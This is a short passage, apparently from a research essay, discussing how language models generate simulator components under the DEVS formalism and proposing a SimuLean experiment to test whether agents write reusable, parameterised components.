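Another approach is to supply rules for how components must connect. In *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans the parts of a simulator and then writes each one separately. The parts can communicate only through declared inputs and outputs, which should make them easier to move to another simulator. But the researchers judge each simulator by whether its record of events fits the description, which again doesn't show whether its parts are reusable.

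Researchers could adapt SimuLean to test whether agents form types. They could remove one kind of element from the library, such as the one that collects items into a batch. They could then ask an agent to simulate stations D1 to D3, which release cartons a full row at a time. The agent might write three separate components, or one with the row length as a parameter. They could then freeze the agent's code and add D4, which has a longer row, to see whether the code still worked.
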